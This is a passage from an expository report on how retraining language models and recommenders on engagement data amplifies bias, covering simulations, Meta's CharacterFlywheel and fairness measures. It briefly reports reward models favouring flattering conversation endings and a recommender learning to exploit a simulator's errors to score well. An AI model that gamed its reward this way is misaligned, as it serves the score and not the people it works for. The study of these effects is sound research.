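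Selection in this experiment was extreme. Under the formula for users' choices, a clear picture of the preferred class was about $e^5$, or 148, times as likely to be picked as a picture of another class. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the experiment is better evidence about repeated selection than about changing tastes. The theorem also doesn't cover the stable result, because at this strength of selection it guarantees a single stable outcome only if user-selected images make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, and the experiment used 10%. Wei and colleagues describe the constants behind the guarantee as worst-case values.

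The composition of the outside data mattered as well as the amount. In another test, the goal was to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output. When outside data made up 50% of the training set and was evenly balanced, the classes each made up between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. When it made up only 33% but was chosen to favour the classes at risk, they each made up between 8.4% and 11.3%.

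These experiments built a preference into the selection. Without such a preference, repeated retraining may not amplify bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that each model becomes more distorted than the last because biased outputs influence people and return as training data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of human nature, and repeatedly trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, the traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

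DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as winners and the original model's as losers, then continued training from the latest model. Traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. When they restarted each round from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared. The formula for the tuned model suggests that this is because a constant lead in reward multiplies the odds again every round when the previous model is the reference, but only once when training restarts from the original. Restarting does not help if the log itself becomes more skewed, because the lead then grows too. The experiment also assumed that users always prefer the newest model, which may not be true of real users.

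### Simulations of recommendation systems

Researchers studied this loop in recommendation systems before companies began tuning language models on engagement. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users. At every step, each user chose one item and ten new items arrived. A user's choice depended on how appealing each item looked, weighted by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ was the item's rank in the recommendations. An item in fifth place had to look 3.6 times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

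The researchers measured how similarly two users behaved with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. They compared this with the same users' overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items. When the system trained only once, similar users overlapped slightly more than this baseline, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained at every step, the excess kept growing under every method tested except random recommendations, and users gained nothing from it.

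The losses were uneven, and users who got less value from their recommendations had generally become more like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system harms people whose tastes its simplified profiles describe badly. This is a correlation among simulated users who had no gender or race, so we can infer that people with unusual tastes are likely to lose out, but not which demographic groups would. Two methods could also make users equally alike while dividing attention among items very differently, so a company that tracks only how alike its users become could miss a growing disadvantage for some authors or topics.

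Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million film ratings by 6,040 people on the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the new ratings joined the data. If $\bar P_t$ is the average popularity of the films in the data, then

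$$\bar P_{t+1}\approx \bar P_t+\frac{K}{|D_t|+K}\,\theta_t$$

where $|D_t|$ is the number of existing ratings, $K$ is the number of new ones and $\theta_t$ is how much more popular the recommended films are than those in the data. Popularity rises as long as $\theta_t$ is positive. A large stock of old data slows the rise. If each user added one film, and the recommended films had 1,000 more ratings on average than films in the data, the average would rise by only about 6. A company that trains only on its latest log has no such buffer.

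The average popularity of recommendations rose under all three methods tested, and the share of films recommended to anyone fell. Women supplied 25% of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's. The mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's larger share of the data. Profile length may also have contributed. Women had rated an average of 144 films each and men 174, so adding the same number of films would change a woman's profile more. The simulated users also accepted films based on rank alone, whatever the genre. The simulation therefore shows how a system's record of women's tastes can drift, but it doesn't show that their actual tastes would change.

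### When faithful copying limits amplification

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines when such a loop remains stable. In its setting, each round adds $m$ new examples labelled or written by people and $k$ labelled or written by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

One example of the problem uses photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every ambiguous worker a nurse, which makes the next dataset more skewed. If the model instead picks labels at random in proportion to the data, it labels two-thirds of these workers nurses and the skew stays the same.

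Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's bias can differ, on average, from the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if this gap doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Let $b$ be the excess bias in the training data in the long run. The human examples contribute no excess, and the model's contribute at most $b+\delta$, so in the worst case

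$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The model adds its own error of $\delta$ to this, for a total of $(m+k)\delta/m$. If each round adds 1 percentage point of error, the bias can rise by at most 2 points when half the new examples come from people, and by at most 5 points when a fifth do. The bias can rise without limit when no new examples come from people.

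Their experiments show how much depends on $\delta$. An image classifier trained on a dataset that was half dogs copied this proportion closely, and the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new examples. A second model labelled people's gender in pictures of activities. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first version gave female labels 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male. With an initial gap of 20 points, the theoretical limit exceeded 100% in both cases, so it did not constrain how biased the predictions could become.

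For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. They compared nucleus sampling, which chooses each token at random from the more likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most likely completion as a whole. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetition, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the estimated limit. The share of toxic completions did not rise with either method. With beam search, it started at 14.5%, below the 23% for human-written completions, and fell to 11.5%. Repeated retraining can therefore further reduce a trait that the model already produces less often than people do.

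This result gives limited reassurance about engagement data. Reward-based tuning is not designed to copy its data. In the slot example, 70% of the winning texts named group A, but the optimal model at β = 0.1 named group A 99.98% of the time after one round. The limit also assumes that people's new examples stay the same as the original ones, whereas clicks change with what a site displays. And the limit applies to distance from the original data, so a model can stay within it while preserving every bias in those data.

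### A deployed loop: Meta's CharacterFlywheel

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving its AI characters, ran this kind of loop in a live product. Nie and colleagues deployed a model, collected its conversations, trained reward models, tuned the next version and tested it before release. Eight of the 15 versions came after the public launch in July 2024.

For each post-launch version, they randomly assigned users to the new model or the existing one and compared engagement over seven days. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who engaged at least once. The table also gives the share of comparisons in which a reward model for user traffic scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's.

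| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate under the reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

V14 had the largest gain in breadth (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 11.2%), and V13 had the largest gain in depth (17.2% to 21.7%). These are strong results, though some versions also added features such as image generation. Depth is harder to interpret than breadth because it is averaged only over users who engage, and a new model can change who those users are.

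Working on a commercial product, Nie and colleagues tried to predict continued conversations, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, "love" reactions and written feedback, but they kept only the predictions of continued conversations and thumbs-up. Even those two signals proved unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. They also tended to reward a final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer, which is the confusion of popularity with quality described earlier.

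Choosing which conversations to train on caused a similar problem. The team first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average reward scores. But long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. The team switched to prompts whose possible answers varied widely in score.

A habit can also return through the conversation history. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis in the tuned model's answers rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model copied and amplified the style of earlier turns. The reward model might also have favoured an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis and would remain after they were removed.

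Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of traffic from earlier versions raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' judgments up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's. A company therefore has good commercial reason to keep retraining on recent reactions, even though data from outside that loop would do more to limit a skew.

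Besides trained annotators, Meta's safeguards included removing near-duplicate prompts, monitoring language and region, and adjusting the mix of conversations to match either actual traffic or preset targets. The 3% cap applied to each character rather than each topic, so ten popular characters of the same kind could still fill 30% of the sample.

After V12's failure, the team set a ceiling of 65% for win rates under the reward model. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within it, but they report 68.1% for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth. A high win rate is a warning sign but doesn't reliably indicate failure. The warning was clearer for V12 because its win rate fell to 43.7% on internal conversations while rising on user traffic.

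Nie and colleagues report no engagement results by gender, race, age or language group, and an average gain can hide a loss in one group. If all users started at the same level of breadth, and 80% gained 12% while the other 20% lost 4%, the overall gain would be 8.8%, the same as V14's. Each test also compared a new version with the one before it, so a gap that grew slowly over many versions could be too small to notice in any single test.

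Their nearest equivalent to group results is a check of whether the model answered in the user's language. Between V13 and V15, the match rate rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi, from 45% to 87% for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. The reward model had favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, and the team collected extra preference pairs to correct this. A reward model in a real loop can therefore put one group of users at a disadvantage, and developers can reduce that disadvantage once they measure it, but these results don't show whether the loop had made it worse over time.

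### Rewards from simulated engagement

A company can also replace live reactions with predicted ones. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on logs from a Chinese short-video platform. The model predicts whether a user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video, based on the video's description and the user's last 150 interactions. A smaller model then learns to recommend items by proposing several for the same user and receiving the larger model's predictions as rewards.

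The method addresses a gap in logs, which record a user's reaction only to the item shown. It worked reasonably well on new kinds of data. When choosing among four options, the smaller model picked the item a user had preferred 38% to 43% of the time for books, films and local businesses. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a model that imitated the simulator's written reasoning was right 35% to 41% of the time. On film reviews, the simulator's predicted ratings correlated at 0.70 with the real ones.

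However, even with the user's history held fixed, the circumstances that shaped the training data can still affect the simulator's predictions. Its inputs describe the video and the user's past reactions, but not where or when the platform showed the video. If certain topics got more likes because they were placed better, the simulator can learn to predict more likes for those topics and so give them higher rewards. The user's history also depends on earlier recommendations, so, like the jazz lover's log, it can miss interests that the service never catered to.

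The data preparation introduced other differences from real use. Li and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 150 interactions, so light and new users had no influence on the simulator. They also made rare reactions more common in the examples it learned to predict, raising dislikes from about 2% to 11%. This helps the simulator learn about dislikes but may make its predicted rates wrong for ordinary traffic.

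The simulator stayed fixed while the smaller model trained, so its errors did not grow through new clicks, but the smaller model could still learn to exploit them. In a ten-step test, the same simulator played the user and awarded the points, so the results show that the smaller model learned to score well with the simulator, not that people would be more satisfied. Li and colleagues ran no live test, and they acknowledge that the simulator does not model how a platform allocates exposure. If a company deployed the recommender and retrained the simulator on the resulting logs, the loop would begin again, because the simulator's earlier mistakes would affect which reactions it could learn from.

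## Fairness concepts and how to measure amplification

Retraining can change the share of a model's outputs that are about a group, but the new share alone does not show that the model treats the group unfairly. Judging fairness requires a standard for what the share should be. Researchers have proposed several standards, mostly for loans, university admissions and search results, where a system chooses among known candidates.

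To adapt these standards to generated text, suppose a company has a pool of candidate texts. Let $G$ be the group a text concerns. Let $Q$ be 1 if independent readers judge the text good and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be 1 if the reward model scores the text highly enough for tuning to favour it and 0 otherwise. The same definitions work if $G$ is the author's group.

### Equal rates and equal opportunity

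Demographic parity requires the reward model to favour texts about each group at the same rate:

$$P(S=1\mid G=a)=P(S=1\mid G=b)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this standard can rule out a perfect system and allow a careless one. Suppose the pool has 100 texts about each group, and 60 of the texts about group A and 40 of those about group B are good. A perfect reward model would favour exactly the good texts and fail, because its rates would be 60% and 40%. A reward model that favoured 50 good texts about A and 50 randomly chosen texts about B would pass, although about 30 of its choices for B would be poor.

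Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the good texts:

$$P(S=1\mid G=a,\,Q=1)=P(S=1\mid G=b,\,Q=1)$$

The perfect reward model passes this test because it favours every good text about either group. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires the model to favour poor texts about both groups at the same rate, so that a company cannot fill one group's share with bad writing.

The fairness of equal opportunity depends on how quality is measured. If the company uses clicks for $Q$, a reward model that predicts clicks perfectly will pass the equal opportunity test, no matter why the clicks are unequal. Kusner and Loftus raise the same problem for loans in a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Among applicants who would repay, a lender may give loans at equal rates to those with and without disabilities.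 But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people will be able to repay, and the test does not measure this effect.

### Exposure and historical shares

A favoured text may still reach few readers. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore treat readers' attention as the thing to divide fairly. One of their standards makes exposure proportional to merit:

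$$\frac{E_a}{M_a}=\frac{E_b}{M_b}$$

Here $E$ is the average exposure of a group's texts and $M$ is their average merit. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a one-sided version for individual items, in which a better item may get more exposure than a worse one, but no more than in proportion to its merit.

Singh and Joachims give the example of a job site with six applicants. Employers find the three men relevant 80%, 79% and 78% of the time, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75% of the time. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If exposure falls with position $j$ as $1/\log(1+j)$, the women get 45% less exposure than the men on average. (The paper gives 30%, which is close to the 29-point difference between the men's and women's shares of all exposure.) If exposure were proportional to relevance, the men would get only 4% more than the women.

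Tuning with a small β resembles sorting by relevance, because content with slightly higher reward can make up nearly all the output. Singh and Joachims avoid this concentration by randomizing the order so that exposure is fair on average. A language model could similarly vary what it writes about from one answer to the next.

Another standard, calibration to historical shares, relies on past behaviour instead of merit. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, consider recommendations fair if each group's share of them matches its share of users' past interactions. They measure departures from this standard with the share gap:

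$$d_g=o_g-h_g$$

For generated text, $o_g$ is group $g$'s share of the model's outputs and $h_g$ is its share of past engagement. A positive gap means the model overrepresents the group relative to past engagement, and a negative gap means it underrepresents the group. To summarise several groups, Jiang, Bao and colleagues average the absolute gaps or subtract the lowest gap from the highest.

### Counterfactual fairness

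All these standards rely on counts and averages. Hardt and colleagues prove that such statistics cannot always distinguish fair systems from unfair ones, because different causes can produce the same figures. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

For a reward model, let $A$ be the author's group, $X$ the other recorded facts about the author and text, and $U$ the unrecorded causes, such as skill. If $R$ is the reward, counterfactual fairness requires

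$$P\big(R_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=r\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(R_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=r\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

for every possible reward $r$ and every other group $a'$. Both sides concern the same author, who really belongs to group $a$. The right side gives the probability of each reward if that author had belonged to $a'$. Calculating it takes three steps: infer $U$ from the known facts, change the group, and recompute everything that the group affects.

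Removing the group label does not guarantee a fair result. Suppose an automatic readability score is

$$X=60-10A+U$$

where $A$ is 1 for authors who write in a certain dialect, and $U$ is the text's true clarity. Two equally clear texts with $U=0$ score 60 and 50. A reward based only on $X$ penalises the dialect without ever receiving the label. A company that knows the label can calculate $X+10A-60$, which equals $U$ and treats the texts alike. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for car insurance, in an example where members of one race buy more red cars but have no more accidents.

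The simplest practical test is to change a name and compare the rewards or the generated texts. But, as Kusner and colleagues point out, changing the name on a job application changes only how employers perceive race, not the other things race affects. A reward model could therefore pass this test and still give lower rewards to text written in a particular dialect.

Counterfactual fairness can fail even when average results look equal. In the Mathematics Stack Exchange experiment, questions had an average score of 1.13 under female names and 1.11 under male names when new and high-reputation accounts were weighted equally. But within each type of account, the gap between female and male names was about 0.6 votes, in opposite directions for the two types.

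Researchers disagree about how different counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva notes that several causal models can fit the same data, even experimental data, but imply different things about what would have happened to a particular person. An algorithm with demographic parity may therefore be counterfactually fair under one model and unfair under another.

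Silva's argument also shows the main weakness of counterfactual fairness, which is that it depends on assumptions about individuals that no experiment can fully check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating the causal model as provisional.

Fairness of this kind can also reduce measured accuracy. Using records of 21,790 US law students, Kusner and colleagues built fair predictors of first-year grades whose errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of a predictor that used race and sex. However, they considered the grades themselves biased, so the fair predictors may have lost some accuracy because they reproduced less of that bias. Likewise, when a reward model predicts clicks less accurately after a fairness correction, part of the reason may be that it reproduces less of the bias in the clicks.

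### Allowing some causal paths

Full counterfactual fairness can be too strict, because group membership may affect engagement in ways that a company considers acceptable. In Kusner and colleagues' simplified account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, for example, women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive courses. Someone who regards the choice of course as free may accept this difference but still object if the university rejected women because of their sex.

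A path-specific definition makes this distinction. Let $Z$ be the facts through which the company allows the group to matter, such as the topic an author chose. The definition holds $Z$ at its actual value $z$ while changing the group:

$$P\big(R_{A\leftarrow a,\,Z\leftarrow z}(U)=r\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(R_{A\leftarrow a',\,Z\leftarrow z}(U)=r\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

Suppose texts by one group have a click rate of 2% and other texts have a rate of 5%. Experiments show that worse placement, readers' reactions to the authors' names and less popular topics each account for one percentage point of the gap. If the company allows only topic to affect scores, the fair scores are 4% and 5%. If it allows none of the three to affect them, both scores are 5%.

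Experiments can estimate the size of each effect, but the company has to decide which effects to allow. Even allowing effects that pass through topic is debatable if, for example, editors assign members of one group to less popular subjects. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) lists related causal standards for groups, including "no proxy discrimination", which forbids effects that pass through a stand-in for the group, such as a name.

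### Measuring amplification

Amplification measures compare a model's skew with the skew in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, developed an influential one for systems that label photographs. For text, $o$ could be an occupation and $g$ a gender. If $c(o,g)$ is the number of texts that contain both, the bias score is

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

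In their example, women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the model's predictions, an increase of 18 percentage points. The average amplification is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_g\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/K}\big[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\big]$$

where $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the model's output, $|O|$ is the number of occupations and $K$ is the number of groups. The sum includes only pairs in which the group has more than an equal share of the occupation.

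*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that this rule can identify the wrong association when one group is larger. The table applies the paper's numbers to text.

| Group | Texts about technology | Other texts | Share about technology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Texts about group A make up 60% of the technology texts, so the measure by Zhao and colleagues associates technology with A. But technology is twice as common in texts about B as in texts about A. A model that wrote about technology in every text about B and in none about A would greatly exaggerate the real association between technology and B. Yet A's share of technology texts would fall from 60% to zero, so measured bias would fall sharply.

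Wang and Russakovsky's replacement first checks whether a group $a$ and a topic $t$ occur together more often than chance would produce:

$$y_{at}=1\ \text{ if }\ P(a,t)>P(a)P(t),\ \text{ and 0 otherwise}$$

It then calculates

$$\text{BiasAmp}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\big[y_{at}\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\big]$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal T|$ are the numbers of groups and topics. To measure the effect of group on topic, $\Delta_{at}$ is the model's rate of topic $t$ among texts about group $a$, minus the rate in the data. In the table's example, it is −1/3 for group A and +1/3 for group B. The formula reverses the sign for A, whose association with technology is negative, and the average is 0.33. It correctly reports amplification.

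Amplification can also be measured in the other direction, from topic to group. A company could ask a model for stories about women and record their occupations, then ask for stories about engineers and record their gender. These tests can give different results, and the older measure combines them. The older measure can also count a general excess of one group as a stronger stereotype. In one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model to match the true share, its average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

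An average near zero can hide large errors that cancel out. A developer could also obtain a negative score by making a model systematically understate real associations. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fairness tests, therefore uses the absolute size of each difference. This prevents cancellation but doesn't show whether a bias grew or shrank, so a company needs both the signed and absolute figures.

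*DPA* (2024) measures how predictable an association is instead of counting how often it occurs. One classifier learns to guess the topic from the group in the original data, and another does the same for the model's output. If their scores are $\Psi_D$ and $\Psi_M$, amplification is

$$\frac{\Psi_M-\Psi_D}{\Psi_M+\Psi_D}$$

Scores of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, give an amplification of 0.09.

Wang and Russakovsky also recommend training several copies of a model, because copies with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in fairness. Of 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

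### One group and three baselines

Generated text usually has no correct answer, so researchers have to choose a baseline for measuring amplification. Wang and Russakovsky found that the same completions from one language model amplified gender stereotypes relative to equal use of "he" and "she", but reduced them relative to US employment figures.

Suppose a group accounts for 30% of past engagement on a site and 45% of the material that independent readers judge comparable in quality. A fine-tuned model gives the group 20% of its outputs. The table compares that 20% with three possible standards.

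| Baseline | Group's share under the baseline | Model's output minus baseline | Output as a fraction of baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past engagement | 30% | −10 points | 67% |
| Material of comparable quality | 45% | −25 points | 44% |
| Equal shares for two groups | 50% | −30 points | 40% |

The shortfall is two and a half times as large when measured against comparable material as when measured against past engagement. If the untuned model had given the group only 15%, the company could report a 5-point improvement.

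The 25-point shortfall has two parts. Past engagement was 15 points below the group's share of comparable material, and the model added another 10. Calibrating to historical shares would correct only the 10 points. If the other 15 came from bad placement or earlier discrimination, a model that exactly matched the historical 30% would have a share gap of zero but still preserve that injustice.

45% may still be the wrong target, because fewer users may want to read about the group's topics, however good the texts are, and the independent readers may have prejudices of their own. The company has to find out why engagement was lower before it can decide how much of the 15-point difference to correct.

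Retraining creates another problem if the baseline moves. Going from 30% to 20% multiplies the group's odds by 0.58. If every round multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the group's share of each new log equals its share of the last model's output, its share falls from 30% to 20%, then 12.7%, then 7.8%. Measured against the latest log, the share gap shrinks from −10 points to −7.3 and then −4.9, even though the group's share keeps falling. A fixed baseline, such as the log before the first round, would show the cumulative loss.

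The average size of the gaps also depends on how a company divides the other groups. Suppose one group's gap is −10 points. If there is only one other group, its gap is +10 points and the average size is 10. If the company divides that other group into seven equal ones, each has a gap of about +1.4 points and the average size falls to 2.5. The first group's gap is the same in both cases, so a company should report it separately.

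### When readers really are prejudiced

The hardest case is when prejudice actually reduces engagement. Suppose an ad quoting a satisfied customer has two versions that differ only in the customer's name, which suggests the majority group in one and a minority in the other. The company randomly assigns readers to a version and gives both versions the same placement. The majority version wins 55% of comparisons because some readers distrust the minority.

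The name itself changes how readers react, so a reward model that learns this difference is causally correct, and there is no confounding to remove. By the formula for the tuned model, a model that starts with both names equally likely and trains at β = 0.1 would quote a majority customer 88% of the time. The reward would accurately describe what gets engagement, but the company would be using it to write ads that favor majority customers because readers are prejudiced.

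Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in lending. Prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, which makes it harder for those members to repay loans. Group membership therefore affects repayment. Under counterfactual fairness, the lender may not use that effect, but it may use qualifications that do not depend on the group. The ad company could likewise reward clarity and accuracy while excluding the effect of the name.

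Standards based on engagement do not detect this problem. If the company defines a good ad as one that people click, the lower rate for the minority version satisfies equal opportunity. Exposure in proportion to relevance has the same weakness. Singh and Joachims note that the 3-point gap between the men and women on their job site could exist because 3% of employers are biased, but their method does not address that possibility.

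Removing confounding can make the output less fair. Suppose ads with minority names happened to get better placement, which raised their click rate by 1 point, while prejudice lowered it by 1 point. The raw log would show no difference between the names, so a reward model trained on it would treat them equally. Correcting for placement would isolate the names' causal effect on clicks, which is the 1-point drop from prejudice, and a reward model trained on the corrected data would penalise minority names.

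However, readers who react to an author's group are not always prejudiced. They may reasonably prefer a description of an illness by someone who has had it, or of a neighbourhood by someone who lives there. An experiment can measure how much the author's identity affects readers' reactions, but not whether the reason for the effect is acceptable.

Ignoring readers' prejudice may also reduce the company's clicks. Kusner and colleagues consider banks that lend fairly to women whose businesses then struggle because prejudiced customers avoid them. They argue that fair lending could still lead to more successful businesses run by women and gradually weaken the prejudice. This is plausible, but they offer it as a long-run hope and do not test it.

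### Predicting the wrong outcome

A widely used American health algorithm shows how much harm an accurate prediction of the wrong target can do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines this commercial algorithm, which identified patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs.

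Cost is related to medical need because sick people need more treatment, but it also depends on access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment and incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. Checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed this, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

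Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than white patients, who had 3.8.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

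Clicks can mislead a reward model in the same way that costs misled the health algorithm. The study also suggests a test. If $r$ is a text's reward and $Q$ is its quality according to independent readers, a fair reward should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid r,\,G=a]=\mathbb{E}[Q\mid r,\,G=b]$$

A reward model is calibrated to quality if texts with the same reward are equally good on average, whichever group they are about. This differs from calibration to historical shares. If texts about one group are consistently better than other texts with the same reward, the reward model underrates texts about that group. A company can test for this by having readers rate a sample of texts instead of its whole log, but the readers need to be less biased than the clicks.

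### Measuring without group labels

Many companies do not know which demographic groups their users belong to. Collecting this data can be expensive, intrusive or, in some settings, illegal. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that group and counterfactual fairness measures do not work directly when this information is missing.

One possible substitute is overall inequality, which requires only a count of each author's engagement. Two such measures are the Gini coefficient, used earlier for song downloads, and the share of all engagement that goes to the top 1% of authors.

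Inequality between individuals need not match inequality between groups. Suppose two authors in one group get 10 and 20 clicks, and two in another get 30 and 40. The group averages are 15 and 35, and the Gini coefficient across all four authors is 0.25. If the authors with 20 and 40 clicks swap totals, both averages become 25 but the Gini coefficient doesn't change. If instead each group divides its clicks equally among its members, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.20 but the gap between the group averages stays the same.

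Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, tested whether the two kinds of inequality rise and fall together in practice. They used Twitter accounts linked to US voter records, which supplied the users' gender, race, age and political affiliation. Their data covered 269 million tweets from 174,600 users who posted at least once every month in 2021. They measured engagement as the number of likes and retweets.

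For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient, the top 1% share and two measures of the gaps between groups:

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\bar I_k-\bar I\big|,\qquad \text{IMM}=1-\frac{\min_k\bar I_k}{\max_k\bar I_k}$$

$\bar I_k$ is the average engagement of authors in group $k$, $\bar I$ is the mean of those averages, and $K$ is the number of groups. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average gap between $\bar I_k$ and $\bar I$, while the inverse min/max (IMM) compares the worst-off group with the best-off. For two groups averaging 15 and 35 clicks, the MAD is 10 clicks and the IMM is 0.57.

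Days with more overall inequality tended to have larger gaps between groups. Rank correlations between overall inequality and MAD reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for combinations such as race and political affiliation. Correlations with IMM were generally weaker, so overall inequality is a poorer guide to how the worst-off group is doing. For political affiliation alone, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

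Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality measures as a possible proxy for average group gaps that cannot be measured directly. But they observed natural day-to-day changes and did not test whether reducing inequality would narrow the gaps. One viral tweet can raise both the top 1% share and the average for its author's group, even if the platform treats every group as before. This effect would be strongest in small groups, which might partly explain the higher correlations for combined characteristics.

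A company could calculate the same inequality measures for the topics or source authors in a model's output. A sudden rise in inequality would be a reason to collect group labels for a small sample and measure the gaps between groups directly. A fall would not show that any particular group had gained, because the model might only have spread its output more evenly among topics that were already popular.

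## What tests on genres, dialects and demographic groups have found

Researchers have applied fairness measures at several stages, from engagement log to tuned model. The earliest tests used the share gap (recommended share minus historical share) to compare groups of films and games rather than people.

### Films and games

In 2024, Jiang, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on film ratings from MovieLens and game reviews from the online shop Steam. In the existing method they used, BIGRec, each training example lists titles from a user's history, and the model is trained to write the next one. Its output may not match any real title exactly, so the system compares it numerically with every real title and recommends the closest. For comparison, they also trained SASRec, a conventional recommender.

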